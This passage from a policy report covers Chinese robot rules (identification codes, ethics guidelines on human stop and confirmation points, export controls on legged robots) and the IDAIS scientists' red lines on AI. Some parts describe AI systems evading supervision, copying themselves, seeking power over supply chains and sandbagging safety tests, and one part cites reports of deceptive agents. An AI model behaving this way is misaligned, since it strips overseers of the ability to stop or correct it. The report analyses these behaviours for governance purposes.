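In November, MIIT also published draft measures that would give every robot leaving a factory its own code, made up of a manufacturer code, product description, serial number and other data. According to the technology site IT之家, in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026), the measures would extend a scheme that began with humanoids to all types of robot. A platform launched in May had already coded more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies. The coding standard is only recommended, but IT之家 notes that it becomes binding in practice once a ministry's rule refers to it.

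### The science ministry on who can stop a robot

The science ministry released its ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. The AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee wrote them. They come closer to addressing loss of control than any other Chinese robot text.

The guidelines define an intelligent robot as one that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and carries out tasks flexibly in unstructured or changing environments. This excludes traditional factory arms, which repeat one programmed motion behind a fence. The definition still covers a wide range of machines, so the drafters made autonomy a main criterion. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a robot's autonomy should help determine its risk grade and how closely people supervise it. TC260's grading principles use a similar but vaguer factor,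 "level of intelligence".

Developers have to keep a robot under effective human supervision, authorisation and "stoppable" control at all times, according to the ethics guidelines reported in Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). The guidelines ask for mechanisms to pause, adjust and terminate the robot's operation and to transfer control to a person, so a stop button alone would not be enough. For a hospital robot that delivers medicines, authorisation would mean that somebody has decided which wards it may enter and what it may carry. A nurse would be able to pause it or end its task, and a person could take over the steering if it stopped in front of a fire door and had to go somewhere else.

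The extra duties apply to highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning and adapt their own behaviour. Tests done before delivery become a less reliable guide to how such a robot behaves over time. Suppose the hospital robot's software rewards fast deliveries, and nurses often stop it for speeding in busy corridors. After some weeks it learns to prefer empty corridors, though nobody taught it to avoid supervision. The stop button still works, but there is seldom anyone near enough to press it.

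The drafters seem to have had this in mind when they told developers to pay close attention to how learning affects how well people can supervise a robot. A robot's behaviour must stay within limits that allow people to supervise it and intervene. For these robots, developers need a dedicated oversight mechanism, a clear division between the robot's decisions and people's, and specific points at which a person must confirm an action. The hospital might let the robot choose among approved corridors but require a nurse's confirmation before it hands over a controlled drug. Developers should repeat the risk assessment and, if necessary, the ethics review after a major update, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting.

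These duties are sensible, and the idea that learning can weaken oversight is more sophisticated than anything in the first AI Safety Governance Framework. But neither Xinhua nor IT之家 describes a test for when this has happened, and the developer responsible for watching for the problem would lose a product by finding it.

The robot guidelines are also probably not binding, although Global Times writes that developers "must" do these things. When the same subcommittee published guidelines on brain-computer interfaces in 2024, it offered them to researchers for reference, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布*.

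They could still gain some force through ethics review. China's 2023 trial measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, require organisations that work on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive areas. A committee member with doubts about a self-learning robot can now cite a ministry document when asking where the confirmation points are.

### MIIT's proposal on identifiers and emotional dependence

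Two days later, on 2 December, MIIT announced its proposal for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. The ministry took comments for one week on this and eight other proposed mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. Drafters have 18 months to write each standard, according to *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), an article on the Russian site 72news.ru that relays the news agency RIA Novosti. A finished text is therefore unlikely much before the middle of 2028.

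The proposal contains two kinds of provision. The first helps the authorities establish who is answerable for a robot. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), says that each machine would have a unique code that nobody can alter, and that the standard would set out the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Investigators could then trace a humanoid that injured someone to its maker and owner, even after a resale, and a maker could recall only the robots from a batch with faulty joints.

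However, an identifier does not let anyone stop a robot. It also identifies only the body, while the robot's behaviour comes largely from a model that the manufacturer may replace overnight. Two humanoids with different codes may run identical software. For an investigation into loss of control, a tamper-proof record of which model was running would be at least as useful as a serial number.

The second sort of provision protects users' feelings and privacy. Whenever it is switched on, a humanoid would have to make clear that it is a robot. It could not offer excessive emotional companionship or encourage users to depend on it, and a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. Owners could switch off the "emotional mode" with one touch, though this would not stop the robot from moving. Robots would also have to encrypt biometric data, and whoever scrapped one would have to erase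 its data irreversibly.

Foreign coverage mostly focused on the second sort. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, relaying CNN in *怕人類愛上機器人？* (2026), linked the proposal to falling marriage and birth rates and reported that Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH had taken part in the drafting. Emotional dependence is a real concern, especially for children and old people who live alone, but the ban has little bearing on whether people can keep control of machines. The one connection is that a person attached to a robot may be reluctant to turn it off. The science ministry's guidelines touch on this by requiring developers of companion robots to assess how hard users would find it to end the relationship.

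Of the two December-era texts, the science ministry's has the stronger provisions on human control, but it is not binding. MIIT's proposed ethics standard would be binding, though the oversight described in its summary is mostly about tracing responsibility. An emergency stop would fit naturally in the companion standard on mechanical safety. MIIT's drafters could also copy the science ministry's confirmation points and duty of reassessment into the ethics standard, and whether they do will be a fair indication of how seriously MIIT takes the science ministry's concerns.

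### From a target for 2025 to 100,000 humanoids a year

In its guiding opinions of October 2023, MIIT called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and wanted them to be an important new engine of economic growth by 2027, according to South China Morning Post's *China says humanoid robots are new engine of growth*. The ministry also called for demonstration production lines and factories with humanoids in fields such as electronics and cars, according to *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

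The ministry considers the first target met and 2025 the first year of mass production. According to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI robots take on high-risk industrial frontiers*, the five-year plan that began in 2026 named embodied AI as a new engine of growth. Local governments have followed, with Shanghai Municipality (2025) publishing a plan to make the city a globally influential hub for embodied intelligence.

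Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said at a State Council press conference on 19 October 2026 that Chinese companies had made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and would probably pass 100,000 by the end of it (Li 2026, *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台*). Another MIIT official had given the same forecast in July (Gong and Zhou 2026, *今年我国人形机器人整机产量有望突破10万台*). To reach 100,000, factories had to make about 60,000 in the second half, 50% more than in the first.

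China's share of the world market is harder to determine. An editorial by the business outlet Yicai, *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026), puts it at 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, without naming a source. In July, MIIT claimed that Chinese companies had developed over half of the world's humanoid models and accounted for nearly 70% of sales of four-legged robots, according to Global Times' *China's humanoid robot products exceed half of global total*. Both humanoid figures may be right, since a few popular models can make up most of the shipments.

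Production figures don't show how much these machines can do alone. Xinhua's report on high-risk work opens with a welding robot that climbs chemical tanks. An operator in VR glasses moves its arms from a control room. Such a machine adds little autonomous physical capability today, but it may add more later because its maker collects data from every job to train the model further. Deploying many remotely operated robots is therefore one way to develop robots that don't need an operator.

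The ministry is also organising demand for robots. Wei described a programme of on-site training and deployment that covers more than 300 kinds of workplace, from warehouses to homes. The programme's planning form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, is on the Beijing city government's website. Provincial industry departments and central state-owned companies are to enter how many robots they will have in use by November 2026. The form's sample entry is for a battery factory, where ten robots are to replace the workers who plug in test cables carrying several hundred volts. The robots should take no more than 15 seconds to insert or remove a cable, and succeed at least 99% of the time.

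There is a good safety reason for that, since the current can injure or kill workers. The performance targets also show that "unmanned" work is far from independent of people. At 15 seconds per attempt, a robot makes 240 attempts an hour, so a 1% failure rate leaves two or three failures an hour for a person or another machine to fix. The form then has boxes for copying the deployment across the company, across the industry or into other industries. It has a space for a target number but none for a maximum.

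Wei's programme also includes safety measures. The ministry plans a monitoring system for the humanoid industry, more testing of product quality and of network and data security, and work on ethics. Wei presented these as a way to support high-quality development, the usual official phrase.

### Export licences for legged robots

On 30 November 2026, the same day as the science ministry's guidelines, the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration announced export controls on legged robots. From 29 December, exporters need a licence to send listed items abroad. IT之家 printed the full official notice in *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). The notice sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on their legs, and a robot that meets any one of them is controlled.

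| Characteristic | Robots with feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 80 kg or more at rated load with battery, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | By radio set or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
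| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The thresholds mostly apply to four-legged robots. The notice exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can be joined into a controlled robot, so an ordinary two-legged humanoid does not need an export licence under this heading. Joints need a licence if they are specially designed for the controlled robots and exceed both 200 newton-metres of peak torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A joint with a peak torque of 210 newton-metres would need a licence only if it weighed less than 2.1 kg.

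The software and technology provisions reach much further, because they cover items designed for any type of legged robot, including humanoids. The listed software consists of robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The provisions also list ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands, task decision-making and the coordination of robot swarms. Only one of the ten, motion and operation control, has an exemption for basic research. Exporters of goods that fall just short of a threshold must declare the exact figures, and customs can hold a shipment if it doubts them.

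The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls protect national security and meet non-proliferation obligations. China gave advance notice to the countries with which it holds export control talks, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The thresholds fit the stated reason fairly well, since long range, tolerance of extreme cold and a satellite link are more useful for reconnaissance than for warehouse work.

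Trade rivalry may also have played a part. CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* (2026) explains that in July the American communications regulator had added foreign-made advanced robots to a list of equipment that companies cannot newly bring to the American market. Chan's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of protectionism. A week or so later, China tightened drone exports to the United States, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that the new licences could signal that China intends to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains. Unlike the drone measure, the robot notice does not single out a country, which is slight evidence against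 retaliation.

The controls apply only to exports. A Chinese factory, police force or army unit can buy a four-legged robot with a range of 20 km without an export licence, while a German company has to wait for the Commerce Ministry to approve the export. Chinese manufacturers may also develop and use swarm coordination freely at home. Reuters had reported in September that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military uses of humanoids, and the notice does not hinder that work.

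The controls could slow the industry indirectly, by reducing the revenue companies can spend on research. Analysts at Citi pointed out that Unitree earns 40% of its revenue overseas, and its shares fell 8% after the announcement, according to UA.News, citing Channel NewsAsia. But the ministry promises to approve applications that comply with the rules, and companies can still sell robots in China if they cannot export them.

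The notice shows that Chinese officials can write numerical thresholds for physical capability and have customs officers enforce them. But these thresholds measure mobility and endurance, so they would cover a robot that a soldier steers by radio as well as one that steers itself.

### No limit on the total

The robot rules cover individual machines and the people around them. None limits how many robots a company or the country may have, or restricts running factories without staff or using robots to build robots. The table compares existing provisions with hypothetical ones that would limit total capability.

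| Subject | Existing or proposed provision | A limit on the total would be, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Each robot has its own code | Operators need approval for more than a set number |
| Workplaces | A robot moves slowly near people | Plants that make robots, chips or generators keep a minimum staff |
| Growing autonomy | Developers reassess a robot after a major upgrade | Regulators reassess a fleet when it takes over another stage of production |
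| Stopping | A person can pause or end a robot's task | People outside the plant can cut off its power and supplies |

A plant could comply with all the rules described here and still be a large step towards machines that reproduce without human labour. For example, 200 humanoids might assemble more humanoids while one engineer watches from another city. Every robot, including the new ones, would have a code. The speed limit near people would not apply because no people would be there, and neither would the rules on companionship. The engineer could pause any machine, take over its controls and confirm each new batch, which would largely satisfy the science ministry.

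If people can stop each robot, they can stop a fleet of 200 or a million, as long as the stop functions fail independently of one another and there are enough people to use them. Both conditions become harder to meet as fleets grow. One faulty or hostile update can disable the stop function on every machine that receives it, and an engineer who can watch ten robots closely cannot do the same for 200. Good rules for single machines therefore reduce the need for limits on the total number but do not remove it.

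The absence of such limits from MIIT's standards is weak evidence that Chinese officials have considered and rejected them. Technical standards describe products, and a national cap on robots would more naturally come from the State Council or the economic planning agency. The state's reasons for wanting robots are better evidence of official thinking. The South China Morning Post and United Daily News both mention slower growth and a shrinking population or workforce, and requiring a minimum number of people in each factory would work against a policy meant to make up for missing workers. The United States' July measure has no such limit either. It shuts out foreign-made robots and leaves American companies free to build as many as they can.

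A Chinese rule that required approval, or even just notification, before an operator exceeded a certain number of robots would refute the claim. So would a staffing requirement for automated plants, or a provision that treated the manufacture of robots by robots as a high-risk activity needing special permission. An ethics committee's refusal of a project on such grounds would also count, though outsiders might never hear of it. An MIIT quota meant to stop companies from making more robots than they could sell would refute the claim as worded, but would have nothing to do with fear of losing control. A fall in output for lack of buyers would not refute the claim.

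The identification scheme is the existing measure that could most easily become a limit on the number of robots. Once a ministry knows where every robot is, it can ration identification codes, much as Beijing and Shanghai ration number plates to curb traffic. Nothing in the November draft suggests such rationing, and its stated purposes are the industry's safety and the management of each robot from production to scrapping.

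Drafting of global guidelines for industrial embodied AI also began in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026), they are to cover autonomous planning and the joint operation of many agents in manufacturing. Such guidelines will almost certainly have to address unmanned factories. The claim will be stronger if the drafters discuss only how to make these factories efficient and interoperable, but a single clause on how many people must remain in them would overturn it.

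## Red lines signed by Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese robot rules set conditions on how a machine may work. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have jointly asked for stricter limits, known as red lines, on capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never have or show, whatever the benefit. Most of these requests come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 dialogue in which experts from different countries talk without speaking for their governments. Its participants drew up five red lines in Beijing in 2024. Whether those lines would stop an AI system from building up its own physical base depends on how a few imprecise words are interpreted.

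### Five meetings, from Oxford to London

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, has run the later ones with local partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record, lists the signatories of the first four statements. In the table, "Chinese" means everyone listed there at a mainland institution, plus the former diplomat Fu Ying.

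| Meeting | Hosts | Chinese signatories | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 of 19 | Shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 13 of 24 | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 11 of 31 | Safety cases, emergency plans, verification |
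| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32 | Evidence that today's systems already resist control |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them | A "legal compact" on dangerous cyber capabilities |

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both headed institutes at Tsinghua University when they signed in Oxford, and Zhang had earlier been president of Baidu. The other two Chinese signatories were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tsinghua AIR (2023), Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, more than 20 experts attended but only some signed.

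The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They did not yet name any red lines, but they called for any system that crossed one to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese wording is stronger. In the English version, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, while in the Chinese version they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licence.

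The Beijing meeting brought in people with more political and commercial influence. Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan signed, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The organisers may have updated these job titles since the meeting. New signatories in Venice included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

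Of the lists of signatories, the Shanghai one has the closest ties to the Chinese state. It includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the academy that tests AI models for the industry ministry. Their signatures do not bind the ministry, but they show that employees of a government research body felt free to sign a text about AI escaping human control.

### The five Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives each red line only a sentence or two. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and wanted researchers to make the lines measurable before any system came near them. Until that happens, people have only the statement's wording to judge whether a system has crossed a line.

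The line on replication and improvement is the broadest. It rules out systems that could "copy or improve" themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems that are at least as capable. A model would clearly cross it if it could find its own files, obtain a server and start a working copy there without anyone's consent. A successful laboratory trial would count, because the line concerns what a system is able to do. Cuthbertson (2025) reported in *AI crosses 'red line' after learning to replicate itself* that researchers at Fudan University had claimed such a result.

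The Beijing red line on self-improvement requires human "assistance" as well as approval, which makes it stricter than it looks. If a company approves a plan for its model to train a successor over the weekend and the staff go home, the model has approval but no assistance. Read literally, the red line prohibits this, although many developers would call it ordinary automation. The word "improve" is also unclear. A robot that learns a better grip from each day's work improves itself without anyone approving each change, and China's science ministry would allow such a robot under supervision. The Beijing signatories probably had something more drastic in mind, but they did not say where ordinary learning ends and prohibited self-improvement begins.

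On power seeking, the signatories wrote that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This line applies only to actions, so a system that could seize control of a data centre but never tried would not cross it, though an AI office assistant that gave itself administrator rights to finish a task faster might. The statement does not define "unduly". If it means without the owner's permission, the line forbids little more than disobedience. If it means against the interest of society, someone has to judge that interest, and the owner may disagree. Any definition of "power" would at least include control of physical assets such as mines or generators.

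The red line on weapons forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A model that guided an untrained group through the design of a pathogen would cross it. "Substantially" needs a baseline, which the London signatories later supplied by citing studies that compared help from AI with internet access alone. "Actors" might also include the weapons laboratories of nuclear states, and those states would be unlikely to accept that restriction.

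This line covers some physical systems, because the two conventions prohibit making and stockpiling biological and chemical weapons. An AI-run plant that produced nerve gas would cross it. For nuclear weapons, the statement mentions only design. Armed drones and robots are not weapons of mass destruction, and none of the five lines deals with them as weapons.

The red line on cyberattacks is crossed if a system can autonomously carry out attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not specify how large a loss counts as serious, or whether an attack is autonomous if a person picks the target and the system does everything else. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes a power cut in a hospital. The line would therefore cover an AI system that hacked a robot manufacturer's update server and sent 10,000 robots out of control, but not one that people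 had put in charge of those robots.

The deception line comes last because it depends on the other four. No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing them. A model that deliberately failed every replication test would violate this line, but it is unclear whether three deliberate failures in ten tests would count as consistent. A system that deceived its testers perfectly would pass, which may be why the signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The deception line applies to a robot only when what it hides bears on another line, so it would cover a robot that hid its ability to build copies of itself but not one that hid a worn joint.

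### An AI system that builds its own hardware

The Beijing statement does not mention robots or factories. Its red lines on replication and power-seeking could still apply to an AI system that directs factories making its own hardware. Whether they do depends on what the factory does and who agreed to it.

| What the system does | "Copy or improve itself" | "Unduly increase its power" |
|---|---|---|
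| Builds robot bodies, and people install the software | Not crossed, because it makes no AI system | Crossed only if it exceeds its orders |
| Builds robots and installs its own model, unasked | Crossed | Very probably crossed |
| Does the same with a manager's approval and technicians' help | Not crossed | Not crossed by the owner's standard |
| Builds faster chips for itself, unasked | Unclear, since "itself" may not include hardware | Probably crossed |

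A company would want to stop a factory that made robots against its orders, whether or not scientists had signed anything. A factory that operates with approval is a harder case, and a more likely one. Suppose a board lets its AI system run a robot plant, and a year later a chip plant and a copper mine, because each step saves money. The directors approve every step, and some technicians always help. After ten years, nobody else knows how to run the chain. No single action was undue and every copy was approved, yet people have lost much of their ability to stop the system by withholding their labour.

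"Unduly" could cover this if it meant undue by society's standard. A regulator might then say that no AI system should control a supply chain that people can't operate without it, even if the owner has agreed. The Beijing wording allows that reading but doesn't require it. The red line on AI systems that "copy or improve" themselves can't be read that broadly, because it only prohibits doing so without explicit human approval and assistance.

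One problem is that the red lines apply only to AI systems, not to the people who own them. Zeng Yi, who signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, wrote with Guan and other colleagues that red lines should constrain "related AI actors" as well as advanced AI. Red lines for companies could forbid them to approve certain kinds of factory, which red lines for AI systems cannot do.

### What the Venice signatories added

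The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, addresses enforcement. The most developed of its three proposals is a safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Scientists would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited tests. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

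To replicate itself, for example, a model must find its own files, obtain a computer, move the files there and start the copy. Regulators might set the early warning at completing two of these four steps without help. A model that managed one step could go on sale after routine tests. If its successor managed three, the developer would have to explain why the remaining step was out of reach, or what would stop the model if it wasn't. Independent auditors would check this explanation, and states could require experts to approve it before further training or release. This improves on the Beijing red lines because somebody has to act before a system crosses one.

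The signatories proposed that monitoring continue after release, with automatic checks that would safely shut down a model "if operated in an out-of-scope environment". They may have been thinking of software, but the idea also suits robots. If a developer had shown only that a model was safe for writing text, the checks should shut it down when somebody used it to steer an excavator. The signatories also suggested reports on where companies integrate AI into critical systems. A government could use these to learn how far its power stations rely on AI.

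Under the emergency proposal, national authorities would register models, collect incident reports and agree on tripwires and contingency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together. States could deny market access to developers that did not comply, an idea already in the Beijing statement.

Verification is the hardest part, because states would need to check each other's claims without exposing commercial or military secrets. The signatories listed independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted a group of global funds to pay for research into verification. These tools are suited to checking training runs. A chip's record of how long it was used for training would not show how many robots a factory had shipped or how many people it still employed.

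### Evidence of deception in Shanghai, and misuse in London

The Shanghai participants stated that some existing AI systems are both able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and cited examples of deception by AI systems as evidence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the danger of losing control mostly in the future. (Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.)

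The signatories wanted states to require safety evaluations from developers, with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They asked the international community to set verifiable global red lines and create a body to coordinate standards and checks. They also wanted investment in systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

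The Shanghai red lines concern actions that AI must never take, whereas the earlier Beijing lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception also covered the ability to do these things. A model that could copy itself but never did would cross the Beijing line but not the Shanghai one. Governments may find a rule about actions easier to accept, because a model with these abilities can be useful. But such a rule gives warning only after an AI has acted, and even a single case of replication may be unacceptable.

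In London, the signatories focused on people who misuse AI. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they called on the United States and China in particular to coordinate. They also urged governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to set them in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises. They mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems only near the end, as a future risk. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text of the statement in both languages.

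The London text does not mention red lines, although it describes systems that may have crossed one. Two years earlier in Beijing, participants in the same series had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. In London, participants wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. If such systems crossed the Beijing line, the Oxford signatories would have had them shut down, along with all their copies. The London signatories proposed testing them, delaying their release and checking the identity of users.

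One defence of this change is that a person still directs most of these attacks, so the systems are not acting autonomously. The change may also be realistic, given how much companies and governments rely on these models. Either way, it suggests that a red line against a capability is hard to keep once the capability exists and people want it.

### Open letters and company promises

Two open letters in the autumn of 2025 addressed a much larger public. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively while people were giving them more autonomy, and urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In October, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence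 until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would stop companies from building a whole class of systems, whereas the Beijing red lines only restrict what systems can do.

The IDAIS statements are better evidence of common ground than signatures on an open letter. People who sign a letter accept a finished text, while the IDAIS participants spent days working out wording that both Chinese and Western colleagues could sign. Smaller joint efforts include a 2025 statement by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, issued when they launched a research network on AI development and governance, AIR Net (2025).

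In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments promoted by CAICT and the industry alliance it runs. Five more companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms supplier ZTE, had joined by July 2025, when CAICT and others released an updated version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be transparent about their models. A new seventh commitment covers taking part in international discussions.

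The sixth commitment is closest to the red lines. In 2024 it covered advancing frontier safety research and mentioned agents and embodied AI. The 2025 version covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that it no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. The drafters may have wanted wording that would not become outdated, but a robot company can now sign without committing to anything specific to robots.

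CAICT has also collected 43 examples of how companies keep these promises. Concordia AI found these disclosures generic and of little help in understanding what any one company does. The commitments also don't specify what a company should do with a model that crosses a red line. They are useful mainly because they give CAICT a reason to keep asking companies about their practices.

### How representative the signatories are

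The IDAIS signatories are not a representative sample of Chinese scientists, because the organisers chose whom to invite and participants who disagreed could decline to sign. In Shanghai, a third of the Chinese signatories (5 of 15) worked for the two institutes that co-hosted the meeting. People who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks from AI are also likely to take those risks seriously already, which may partly explain the "remarkable agreement" on red lines that Toby Ord of Oxford University found in Beijing, as reported by Silicon UK.

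Few signatories come from industry. Zhipu and ByteDance each had a signatory in Beijing, but neither company appears on the Shanghai list, where the only Chinese developers are smaller firms such as StepFun. Nobody signed any of the first four statements for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or any robot manufacturer. The missing manufacturers include Unitree, whose chairman helps write the industry ministry's robot standards.

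Even the best-connected signatories speak only for themselves. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), another joint text, has a steering committee that includes Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It states that contributors gave their views in their "individual capacities". This disclaimer is normal, but it would let any government disregard the text.

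Several Chinese signatories have access to officials that few scientists elsewhere have. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the CnAISDA network. At CnAISDA's session in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state economic planner, confirmed that the network's members had set it up "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had said so in public before. Concern about self-improving AI extends beyond the signatories. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the conference that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what humans can predict and control.

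On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, participants presented their red lines in person to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception, and the officials may just have been polite to eminent guests.

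During the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who signed the statement, met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. In the official account, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city's development. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Neither readout lists the risks they discussed. These meetings show that officials at the highest levels have heard the argument from its best-known advocates, but not that they agree with it.

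### Whether the statements have changed anything

There is a strong case that the scientists' joint statements have not made progress. The Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice, signatories asked instead for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending, and the London statement gave no figure. The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register powerful models "immediately", but TC260's 2024 framework only proposed a register. Concordia AI, which is sympathetic, concedes that much of the Shanghai text repeats earlier statements. A sceptic could add that the red line on cyberattacks received less attention once enforcing it would have meant giving something up.

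Some Chinese experts also have doubts. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy titled her article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong 2026). It opens with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. The security analyst Liu Chong objects to fixed red lines in principle.

Defenders reply that such statements slowly influence documents written by others. TC260 listed self-replication and power-seeking as risks six months after the Beijing meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025 has red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, much as the Venice signatories proposed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the concerns of Yao, Xue and Zeng among its reasons for hope. MIRI is an American institute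 that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. It needs China to be willing to join, so it has a motive to interpret the signs generously.

The similarity between these texts does not prove who influenced whom. Zhou Bowen had suggested yellow warning lines and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so the idea may have come to the dialogue from Shanghai. That would weaken the claim that IDAIS changed Chinese thinking, but it would also be stronger evidence of common ground, because Chinese researchers would have reached similar conclusions independently.

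Supporters' favorite precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* links the conferences to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and notes that they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The first major treaty, the partial ban on nuclear tests, came six years after the first conference, so by that measure it is far too early to call IDAIS a failure.

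The five Beijing red lines are harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests. Nuclear negotiators could define a test explosion and detect many of them from a distance. Nobody has yet defined "unduly", and an inspector would not know from the red lines what to look for in a robot factory. The statements have given Chinese and Western experts a shared vocabulary for loss of control, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what any company builds.

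## Chinese laboratory tests of self-replication and of robots run by language models

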